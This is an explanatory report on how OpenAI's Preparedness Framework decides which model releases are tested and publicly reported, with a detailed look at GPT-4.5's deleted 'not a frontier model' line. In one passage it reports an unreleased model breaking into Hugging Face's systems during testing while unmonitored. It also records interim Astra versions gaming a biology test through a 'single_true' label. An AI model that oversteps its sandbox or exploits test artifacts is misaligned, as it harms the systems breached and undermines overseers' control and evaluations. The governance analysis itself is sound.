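# How OpenAI decides which model releases count as frontier and need preparedness reporting

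## What preparedness reporting is and who decides

Preparedness reporting is OpenAI's practice of testing new AI models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe and publishing the results. The rules come from a company policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI issued the first version in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025.

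OpenAI tests some models at length and publishes a long report on them. For others, it relies on a report about an earlier model, publishes a few supplementary pages, or publishes nothing. OpenAI itself decides which releases get which treatment, under rules that it wrote and can change.

### Severe harm and the levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms, such as a model helping with fraud or responding badly to a suicidal user, under other safety policies. Its public safety reports usually cover both kinds of harm, so a long report may contain only a few pages about preparedness.

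Version 2 names three Tracked Categories, the areas in which OpenAI tests for severe harm: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on its own successors). A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and dropped it in 2025. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research. Some press accounts still list harmful persuasion, as Help Net Security did in August 2026.

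Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly worsens an existing danger. In biology, that means giving real help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model would be Critical if, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

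The 2023 version had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two because they had no practical role in its work. Reports from before April 2025 therefore include ratings, especially "Medium", that OpenAI no longer uses.

At first, no OpenAI model had reached even the High threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Three months later it released ChatGPT agent, which it rated High, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recounts. Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI told Axios that the November model's successors might well be High, and in February 2026 it released the first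 model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI was slower to change the policy itself. In Version 2, it said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that revision as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient, and went ahead with the release.

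### From test scores to a release

Approval begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations because staff can run them often enough to keep pace with frequent releases. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a given capability level. Testers try to draw out as much capability as a determined attacker could by using the strongest settings, their best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the model.

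The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much judgment remains once the scores are in. Four tests bear on the High level:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on repairing published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
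| 60 questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are based on human experts' scores. For the virology test, for example, SecureBio, which supplied the questions, recruited 36 virologists, and a score of 30.8% put an expert at the 78th percentile. OpenAI rounded that to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The last column counts refusals as correct answers, because Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions and marking those wrong could understate its ability. This moved the result from below the threshold to above it.

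Three of the four tests pointed to High. OpenAI suspects two of those three have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and it says laboratory studies with human participants might still change the conclusion. It treated Astra as High as a precaution. Astra crossed no threshold on four further tests for the Critical level in biology.

Staff compile such results into a Capabilities Report, an internal document that goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the SAG as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. If there is not enough evidence to decide, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which can be an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, a laboratory study, or an evaluation by an outside organisation.

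For a model over a threshold, staff write a second internal document, the Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. Many releases need little new work at this stage because OpenAI can reuse safeguards it built for earlier models.

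The SAG only advises. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG's participation. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

The public sees a system card, which summarises a model's safety tests, rather than either internal report. OpenAI may redact or condense the preparedness results in the card to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI has separate paperwork for regulators. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. For models covered by those laws, OpenAI prepares a Safety and Security Model Report,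 which is distinct from the system card. OpenAI says it also publishes details of the same assessments in system cards or other launch reports.

### Testing and publishing are separate decisions

Before a release, OpenAI has to decide whether its rules require preparedness tests. Roughly, they do if the release has a plausible chance of reaching a capability level that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubtful cases. Whether to publish the results is a separate question. OpenAI promises publication for "major deployments" in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and "with each frontier model release" in its announcement of that version. It defines neither phrase. It once described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model, but later deleted the statement.

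Under its written policy, OpenAI could test a model, decide that the release is not major, and publish no report. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested the model.

A published report also doesn't guarantee fresh tests of every model it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a "pro" version, which is the main reasoning model using more computation for each answer. OpenAI considered the main model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro version's and did not rerun those evaluations.

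### The forms a public report can take

The fullest form of preparedness reporting is a system card for a single new model, like the one for GPT-6 Astra. More often, one card covers a family of models. The GPT-5 card concentrates on two models and puts evaluations of related smaller models in an appendix. In July 2026, OpenAI published one card for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had published another card two weeks earlier, when GPT-5.6 was available only as a limited preview.

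Shorter documents supplement existing cards. OpenAI calls them addenda or updates and lists them beside the full cards on its *Deployment safety* web page. For instance, an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces GPT-5.2 and refers readers to two earlier cards for its safety approach, which is "largely the same". OpenAI issued a short update report when it revised its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026.

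OpenAI sometimes adds the supplement to the existing document. It published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and added another on a product called dots a week later. A copy saved on launch day would contain neither appendix, so the change log at the top of the current version is worth checking before concluding that a release has no report.

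OpenAI's preparedness reporting for a model may be only one sentence that directs readers to an earlier card. A model may also have no coverage at all. For example, the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's model names whether a release is a new model or a variant. For example, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 have each included a model called Sol. The table lists the main releases in order. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the order of the latest releases, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the newest two to 17 November 2026. The descriptions of those two models follow OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

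| Released | Model or product | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | General-purpose model for text, images and audio |
| December 2024 | o1 | Reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering |
| January 2025 | Operator | Agent that uses a web browser |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Small reasoning model |
| February 2025 | deep research | Agent that searches the web and writes reports |
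| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Very large general-purpose model |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, with mini and nano versions | General-purpose models for software developers |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Reasoning model and a smaller companion |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | Version of o3 that spends more computation on each answer |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Agent that browses and carries out tasks on a computer |
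| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Family of fast and reasoning models, with software that chooses between them |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Coding model |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Model family in the GPT-5 series, with Instant and Thinking versions |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro | Reasoning model and its higher-compute version |
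| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Model family, in limited preview from June |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's most capable broadly released model at its launch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Further models in the GPT-6 series |
| September 2026 | dots | Always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Lower-cost models that followed GPT-6 Astra |
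| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Frontier model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work |

When OpenAI decides how to classify a release, it also decides whether outsiders can check its judgment that the release is safe. Astra's full card, for example, describes a biology test that asked the model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it how many would. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred that only one would, from a label in the test's software that contained the words "single_true". It disclosed the flaw and retired the test. A biologist outside the company can read that passage, look at the other tests and their thresholds, and argue that OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion. If a release has only a sentence referring readers to an earlier card, the biologist has no new scores to examine.

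## The written rules for testing and publishing

OpenAI has had two sets of rules on which models to test. The 2023 framework, known as the beta, applied until version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025, so GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came under the beta. Neither version lists the models it covers, so staff have to apply general wording, much of it loose, to each release.

OpenAI's promises to publish results grew up separately, partly in pledges to governments, and they use different words for the releases they cover.

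### The 2023 rule: test when capability changes

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run its evaluations often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This would include running them "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

The compute trigger was one case of a wider duty to test any model whose abilities had changed by more than a trivial amount, so a model with only 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor could still need testing.

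Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new model takes 1.5 times as much computation to train as the last one, and better algorithms make each unit of computation go 1.5 times as far, its effective compute is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as high. That is enough to set off the twofold trigger, although neither factor reached two.

OpenAI did not specify the starting point for measuring the increase, but the natural choice is the last round of tests. On that reading, a model with eight times its predecessor's effective compute has passed three doublings, and OpenAI would have had to run about three rounds of tests along the way. The beta also provided for periodic tests of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. It had no exemption for small models or for models derived from earlier ones.

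A compute trigger is useful because it requires tests for any large enough training run, so nobody has to predict what the model will be able to do. But training compute can be a poor guide to capability. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 announcement of version 2, that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

Version 2 has no compute trigger. Its change log lists twelve key changes but does not mention the removal, so OpenAI's reason can only be inferred. The remark about reasoning models may partly explain it. But the beta already required tests after any non-trivial change in capability, however little training had produced it, so OpenAI could have kept the trigger as a backstop for very large training runs. OpenAI later confirmed the general approach in its Frontier Governance Framework, writing that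 the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

### The 2025 rule: a plausible chance of crossing a threshold

The current rule is in section 3.2 of version 2 of the framework, "Testing scope". OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks.

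The last condition reduces the number of models OpenAI has to examine. Suppose OpenAI has released a model rated High in biology and has written a Safeguards Report on how it contains the danger. A second model with similar abilities and the same protections might also be High in biology, but the existing report covers that risk. Under the general test, OpenAI has to examine the second model only if it might plausibly reach a level that no report covers, such as Critical in biology or High in cybersecurity.

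OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that can carry out tasks over many steps) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
- an existing model under significantly changed conditions, such as open weights, customer fine-tuning or major new features, if the change means that the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies
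- an incremental update or distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Footnote 6, attached to the last example, covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model it has found to be below High. (Quantizing a model means storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run.) These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

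Version 2 requires testing during training in fewer cases than the beta did. OpenAI now selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Under the beta, it was supposed to test periodically regardless of its forecasts.

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides. But Version 2 does not assign anyone to identify unclear cases, and section 3.2 does not instruct product teams to ask SAG about updates they are confident are minor.

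### A decision procedure

Version 2 contains no checklist, but section 3.2, its footnote and the publication rule in section 5.2 amount to something like the following.

1. Has anything changed? A new model, an update and new conditions for an old model all count. If nothing has changed, OpenAI has no new duty to test.
2. Is this a frontier model for release outside the company, or an agent that substantially advances the frontier? If so, OpenAI should test it.
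3. In each Tracked Category, which capability levels does no existing Safeguards Report address? If the release could plausibly reach one of them, OpenAI should test it.
4. Do new conditions, such as customer fine-tuning or open weights, make an existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report a poor fit? If so, OpenAI should test the model under those conditions.
5. Is this an update or a derivative of an earlier model, with some reason to think that capability has risen significantly? If so, OpenAI should test it. If there is no such reason and the earlier model was below High, footnote 6 normally ends the inquiry.
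6. Is the answer still unclear? The SAG decides.
7. Is this a major deployment? If so, OpenAI should publish its preparedness results.

An invented release shows how the questions apply. Suppose OpenAI sells a large model called Larch, which it has rated High in biology and below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement. Larch's Safeguards Report relies on the model's training to refuse dangerous biology questions and on separate software that monitors conversations for them. OpenAI now distils Larch into a cheaper model, Larch Mini, and gives it extra training in programming. It plans to sell Larch Mini to software companies and let them fine-tune it on their own data, which OpenAI never allowed with Larch.

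Larch Mini is a new model, so something has changed. It is probably not a frontier model, because it scores below Larch on most general tests. OpenAI could still call it one, because it has no definition that rules this out, but in this example it does not.

In biology, the existing report already covers High, so only Critical remains. Larch was nowhere near Critical, so Larch Mini, a smaller copy, could not plausibly reach it. In cybersecurity, no report covers High, because Larch never reached it. Suppose Larch scored 70% on a hacking test with an indicative threshold of 75%. Larch Mini is better at programming than Larch, so it could plausibly reach the threshold, and OpenAI has to test it.

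If Larch had scored only 20%, High capability in cybersecurity would no longer be plausible, but the planned fine-tuning would still be a problem. Customers could deliberately or accidentally train away some of the refusals that the biology report relies on. OpenAI lists fine-tuning among the changes that can make an old report inapplicable, so it would need to review Larch Mini again for that reason alone. The more important result of that review would probably be a new Safeguards Report.

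Suppose that OpenAI also drops the fine-tuning option, leaving a distilled model that beats its parent by six points on programming tests. The SAG would have to decide this case, because Version 2 gives no figure for a "significant" gain and no method for deciding whether a gain was unexpected. Footnote 6 does not settle the matter either, because Larch is High in one category.

If the Safety Advisory Group orders tests and every score is low, OpenAI still has to decide whether the launch is a major deployment. It could reasonably conclude that a cheap programming model does not qualify and publish nothing.

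### Gaps in the testing rule

The most obvious gap in the rules is that they don't make clear what "frontier model" means. OpenAI's two examples, o1 and o3, are both reasoning models and fit several readings. The term could mean OpenAI's most capable model, one that matches the best in the industry, or one that leads in some important skill. A model that is OpenAI's best but trails a competitor's would count under the first reading but not the second. A specialised model that is the best in the world at one important skill but mediocre at everything else would count only under the third.

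The general test and the examples can also conflict. A new flagship model might be better than its predecessor at writing and mathematics but no better at biology, hacking or AI research. If existing Safeguards Reports address every level it could plausibly reach, the general test does not require new preparedness tests. But OpenAI's list of examples includes "every frontier model", without exceptions.

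The fourth example covers updates with *unexpectedly* large gains, so it does not apply if OpenAI set out to make an update much more capable and succeeded. OpenAI may have assumed that a planned gain of that size would make the model a frontier model, or that the general test would apply. Either could be true, but neither is certain for a mid-sized model that starts well below the leading models.

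A reader working out what OpenAI must do could give the general test priority over the four cases, since OpenAI presents them as examples of it. A more cautious approach is to treat a release as covered if it meets the general test or matches any example. This better fits a policy about severe harm, because testing a release unnecessarily takes some staff time, while failing to test one that needed it could do far more damage. The procedure above uses this approach.

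The choice between these approaches matters more as OpenAI's models become more dangerous. When OpenAI adopted version 2, none of its models had reached High, the lowest threshold. Each new Safeguards Report can remove a threshold from the general test. Astra has now reached Critical, the framework's highest level, in cybersecurity. If Astra's Safeguards Report also addresses the risks of its successors, the general test, read literally, gives OpenAI no further reason to test those models for hacking ability.

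OpenAI has not used this reading to stop testing. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, more than two months after Astra's release, has a section on evaluations for Critical cybersecurity capability. But if the general test no longer requires such evaluations, the obligation to run them depends mainly on the phrase "every frontier model", which OpenAI has not defined.

OpenAI has to test updates and distilled models if their capabilities have increased unexpectedly, but it may not discover the increase without testing. It could run its automated evaluations on every release, since it designed them for frequent use, or use ordinary benchmarks as a first screen, but Version 2 requires neither. A general benchmark of coding or reasoning might miss an improvement in, say, troubleshooting virology experiments.

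The rule on updates also doesn't specify which earlier model to compare an updated model with. If five updates in a row each added four points on a hacking test, staff who always compared a model with its immediate predecessor could miss the total gain of 20 points, because no single update would look significant. Comparing each model with the last one that went through the full set of tests would avoid this problem.

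Footnote 6 covers only models derived from a model below High, so it doesn't settle how to treat derivatives of High models. All of OpenAI's models were below High in April 2025, but later ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol are not. Anyone classifying a fine-tuned version of a High model has to apply the general test and ask whether the original model's Safeguards Report still addresses the risks.

Whether a safeguard carries over to a derivative model can depend on the type of safeguard. Version 2 describes three main ways to contain misuse: making the model robustly refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. Monitoring and access controls are separate from the model, so they can carry over to a derivative if OpenAI sells it through the same channels. Further training can change a model's refusals, so a Safeguards Report that relies heavily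 on them is weaker evidence about a derivative than one that relies on monitoring.

On the better reading of footnote 6, OpenAI needs a specific reason to rely on the old report for a derivative of a High model. The footnote limits its presumption to derivatives of models below High, and that limit would serve no purpose if derivatives of High models got the same presumption. OpenAI could argue that a derivative is usually no more capable than the original and so raises no new risk. That is often a fair point about capability, but it does not explain why OpenAI included the limit.

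The footnote is ambiguous even for derivatives of less capable models. It excuses them from "additional safety measures", which might mean new safeguards, new tests or both. The footnote is attached to a rule about testing, which suggests that the phrase includes tests. A stricter reader could argue that it excludes them, because OpenAI uses tests to find out whether a model needs safety measures.

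### The separate rule on publication

The beta framework had no rule on publishing results for each release. While still planning the framework, OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that it would keep updating its assessment of current frontier models' risk levels. In the beta, this idea became the Scorecard, a running table of risk ratings before and after safeguards. OpenAI promised to update the Scorecard frequently and have qualified outsiders audit the evaluations behind it. It also promised to make reports and decisions available to its board and, with some redactions, to staff. System cards appear in the beta only as one of several safety practices OpenAI already had.

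Section 5.2 of version 2 is more specific. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish:

- the scope of the testing
- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category
- its reasoning for the decision to deploy
- any other information about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive
- for a model beyond a High threshold, information about the safeguards

OpenAI has to provide something under each heading on this list, even if it redacts parts. A sentence saying that a model is no riskier than its predecessor would not be enough, because it would not describe the scope of testing or include any evaluations.

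Whether a release needs a published report therefore depends on whether it counts as major. Section 5.2 contains one clue, which is OpenAI's statement that it publishes to make the public aware of "the state of frontier AI capabilities". This suggests that a release is major if it reveals something new about what AI can do. On this reading, a cheap model that performs worse than an existing one is not major, even if it becomes the default for hundreds of millions of people. A launch on that scale would clearly be major in the ordinary sense of the word. The stated purpose favours the narrower reading but doesn't require it.

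The publication rule can also apply to a model that the testing rule does not cover. For example, OpenAI might have no duty to test a commercially important update to ChatGPT's main model that has no plausible chance of crossing a new threshold, but still regard it as a major deployment. Section 5.2 would then call for publication of preparedness results that do not exist. A short document pointing to the previous model's results would be a sensible response, though the framework does not provide for one.

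Section 5.2 sets no deadline for publication, and the early history suggests that this matters. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report from February 2025, dates the GPT-4o system card to August 2024, three months after the model became available. In the same report, OpenAI promised a card for deep research before it expanded access, so the initial users would have the product before the card.

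OpenAI also does not promise to announce when it has decided not to test a release, so the public sees only that there is no report. Employees, however, can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework through an internal policy. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the group's reasoning, but if a team never refers a release to the SAG, there may be no such document to request.

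### Pledges to governments

In July 2023, before the Preparedness Framework existed, OpenAI and other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to report on all new significant public releases within the commitments' scope. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

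Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the White House commitments defined their scope. Commitments that referred to particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. The text indicated that frontier by listing models then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

This definition is clearer than "major deployments", but it has become ambiguous because "current" could mean the models of July 2023 or the models available now. Under the first reading, the threshold is fixed, and a small, cheap model from 2026 may be far above it. Under the second, the threshold rises as the industry advances, and only a model that beats everything else on the market is in scope. The named models support a fixed threshold, while the evident aim of concentrating on the most powerful systems supports a moving one. Neither reading settles what "significant"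 means.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI signed in connection with the Seoul summit in May 2024, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A model that only equals the leading model would meet this definition, but it would fail the White House test if that test's bar moves as the leading models improve. The Seoul commitments were mainly about how companies assess severe risks, set thresholds and explain their policies. They included a general pledge of transparency but did not require companies to publish a system card for each model.

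In its February 2025 progress report for that month's Paris summit, OpenAI said that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". It listed cards for the image generator DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision capabilities, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and Operator. The list suggests a broad idea of a frontier system, because DALL·E 3, Sora and GPT-4's vision, a new ability in an existing model, are not frontier models in the sense that o1 and o3 are.

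"Regularly" describes a habit, not a promise to publish every time. Still, OpenAI offered these cards as evidence that it was meeting its commitments. That broad use of "frontier" would be hard to reconcile with a very narrow one for later releases.

The promises and descriptions that bear on publication differ mainly in the releases they cover:

| Date | Document | Releases covered | Definition |
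|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | New significant public releases within scope | More powerful overall than the industry frontier |
| February 2025 | Progress report by OpenAI | "New frontier AI systems" | None, but a list of examples |
| April 2025 | Version 2, section 5.2, by OpenAI | "Major deployments" | None |
| April 2025 | Announcement of version 2 by OpenAI | Each frontier model release | None |

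The two statements from April 2025 are the most relevant to recent releases, but they cover different sets of releases. A popular new product built on an old model could be a major deployment without being a frontier model. If OpenAI offers a frontier model to a few hundred researchers, that might not count as a major deployment. Since OpenAI made both promises publicly and withdrew neither when it introduced version 2, it is reasonable to expect a report whenever either one applies. If they conflict, Section 5.2 carries more weight because it is part of the policy.

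### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the company as "in the process of rewriting" it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI itself wrote, more mildly, that it would "evolve" the framework, and it set no date.

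OpenAI made the announcement because it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

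That incident was a monitoring failure, but the preparedness tests in section 3.2 depend on the same kind of judgment. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs because it considered those the riskiest. Section 3.2 depends on someone estimating, before the tests, whether a model has a plausible chance of being dangerous, so a similar underestimate could leave a model untested. The incident therefore supports using triggers that don't depend on forecasts, like the compute trigger that OpenAI dropped.

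The new monitoring rule is more concrete. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). "Sol" here means GPT-5.6 Sol, not the later models of that name. For Astra, the requirement has covered all tool use since 7 August. The Sol threshold is easier to apply than the word "frontier" because staff can compare a new model's scores with Sol's, though this still requires some testing.

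OpenAI did not say in August whether it would change the rules on which releases to test or publish. It said the revised framework would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. That suggests more attention to models before release, a stage where version 2 relies heavily on forecasts. The revised framework may still not define "frontier model" or "major deployment".

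OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 of the framework by early December 2026. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The GPT-6.2 card from November uses version 2's three Tracked Categories and two levels. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published a day after that card, organises the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. This resembles the direction OpenAI described in August, but the publication is not a new edition of the framework.

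The delay is awkward because version 2 has the least detail on the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that if a model became Critical in any Tracked Category, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The appendix to version 2 covers only the High level. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It then set out safeguards for Critical capabilities in its September announcement about Astra. Readers therefore need both the policy and that launch announcement to know what OpenAI requires of a Critical model.

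OpenAI also promised in version 2 to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, so a review was due by April 2026. OpenAI may have carried one out and decided to change nothing, since it did not promise to publish the outcome. Without a newer text, section 3.2 still governs which releases OpenAI must test and section 5.2 which results it must publish, including for models released after the August announcement.

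## A very large model that does not lead on tests: GPT-4.5

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model, as a "research preview" for developers and for subscribers paying $200 a month. It had better factual knowledge than OpenAI's earlier models, and testers found its conversation more natural. But it did worse than several other OpenAI models at mathematics, at programming and on most preparedness tests. GPT-4.5 would therefore count as frontier under a rule based on size, but probably not under one based on test scores.

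OpenAI built GPT-4.5 by scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Unlike o1 and o3-mini, it was not a reasoning model. Two former employees told Kahn (*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025) that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad improvement the company wanted.

### The deleted sentence

OpenAI (2025) began the preparedness chapter of the original system card with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". In the same sentence, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model and claimed that the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x".

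OpenAI's two reasons were that GPT-4.5 introduced no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with earlier reasoning models, and that it performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most preparedness evaluations. The first reason is nearly circular because it uses "frontier" to explain "frontier" without defining it. The second is specific, and readers can check it against the results in the system card.

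OpenAI removed the sentence the same day. VentureBeat quotes the full sentence and reports that it is missing from the final card. The article mentions other "notable differences" without listing them, and does not report that OpenAI cut the two reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* web page still has the original introduction and the four risk ratings.

| Statement in the original card | After the edit |
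|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model | Deleted |
| It improves on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold | Deleted |
| It is OpenAI's largest model | Deleted from the preparedness chapter, kept in the introduction |
| Tests found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models | Kept |
| Medium risk in two categories and low risk in two | Kept |

Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Kahn writes that OpenAI published the card alongside the model and deleted the line hours later. According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the public saw the original card before the launch livestream, and the version linked from the launch post already lacked the line. VentureBeat describes the earlier version as a leak.

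Kahn found the reasons for the deletion "unclear", while VentureBeat reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the line had turned out to be inaccurate. The spokesperson did not say which part was wrong. The error was presumably in the frontier label, the efficiency figure or both, because OpenAI kept the claim about size in the introduction. If only the figure had been wrong, OpenAI could have corrected it and kept the label, so the deletion is some evidence that OpenAI doubted the label too. The evidence is weak because an editor in a hurry might have cut the whole sentence to remove a wrong figure.

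The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the label at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, agreed and explained that the wording mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models. If the company can decide after training that its largest model is not a frontier model, it can exempt that model from those commitments.

GPT-4.5 is hard to classify under the White House and Seoul commitments. It was clearly more powerful than the models named in the White House text, but it matched the best models of February 2025 only in some respects. OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-4.5, so it didn't have to decide whether either commitment applied.

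### The tests that OpenAI ran anyway

OpenAI still tested GPT-4.5 and reported the results, despite the label. It ran automated preparedness evaluations throughout training and on early versions after pre-training, and then a final set on the model it launched. It tried different prompts and supporting software to draw out more capability. The original card has about 18 pages on preparedness, in the chapter that opens by saying the model is not a frontier one.

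The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so GPT-4.5 qualified. The framework then had four categories:

| Category | Rating | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN) | Medium | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
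| Persuasion | Medium | Best results so far on OpenAI's persuasion tests |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Too little progress in exploiting real-world vulnerabilities |
| Model autonomy | Low | Too little progress in self-improvement, in acquiring resources or in copying itself out of OpenAI's control |

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5's cybersecurity skills on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. It gave the model a Linux system with common hacking tools and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones. With only one attempt per challenge, its success rate would have been no higher and probably lower.

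The biology results were mixed. GPT-4.5 scored 56% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, against an average human score of 40%. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge it scored 72%, above the 80th percentile score of 63% for experts with PhDs. But it scored only 18% on finding and fixing errors in 108 published laboratory protocols, where the median expert scored 42%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 41.4% on what appears to be the same test.

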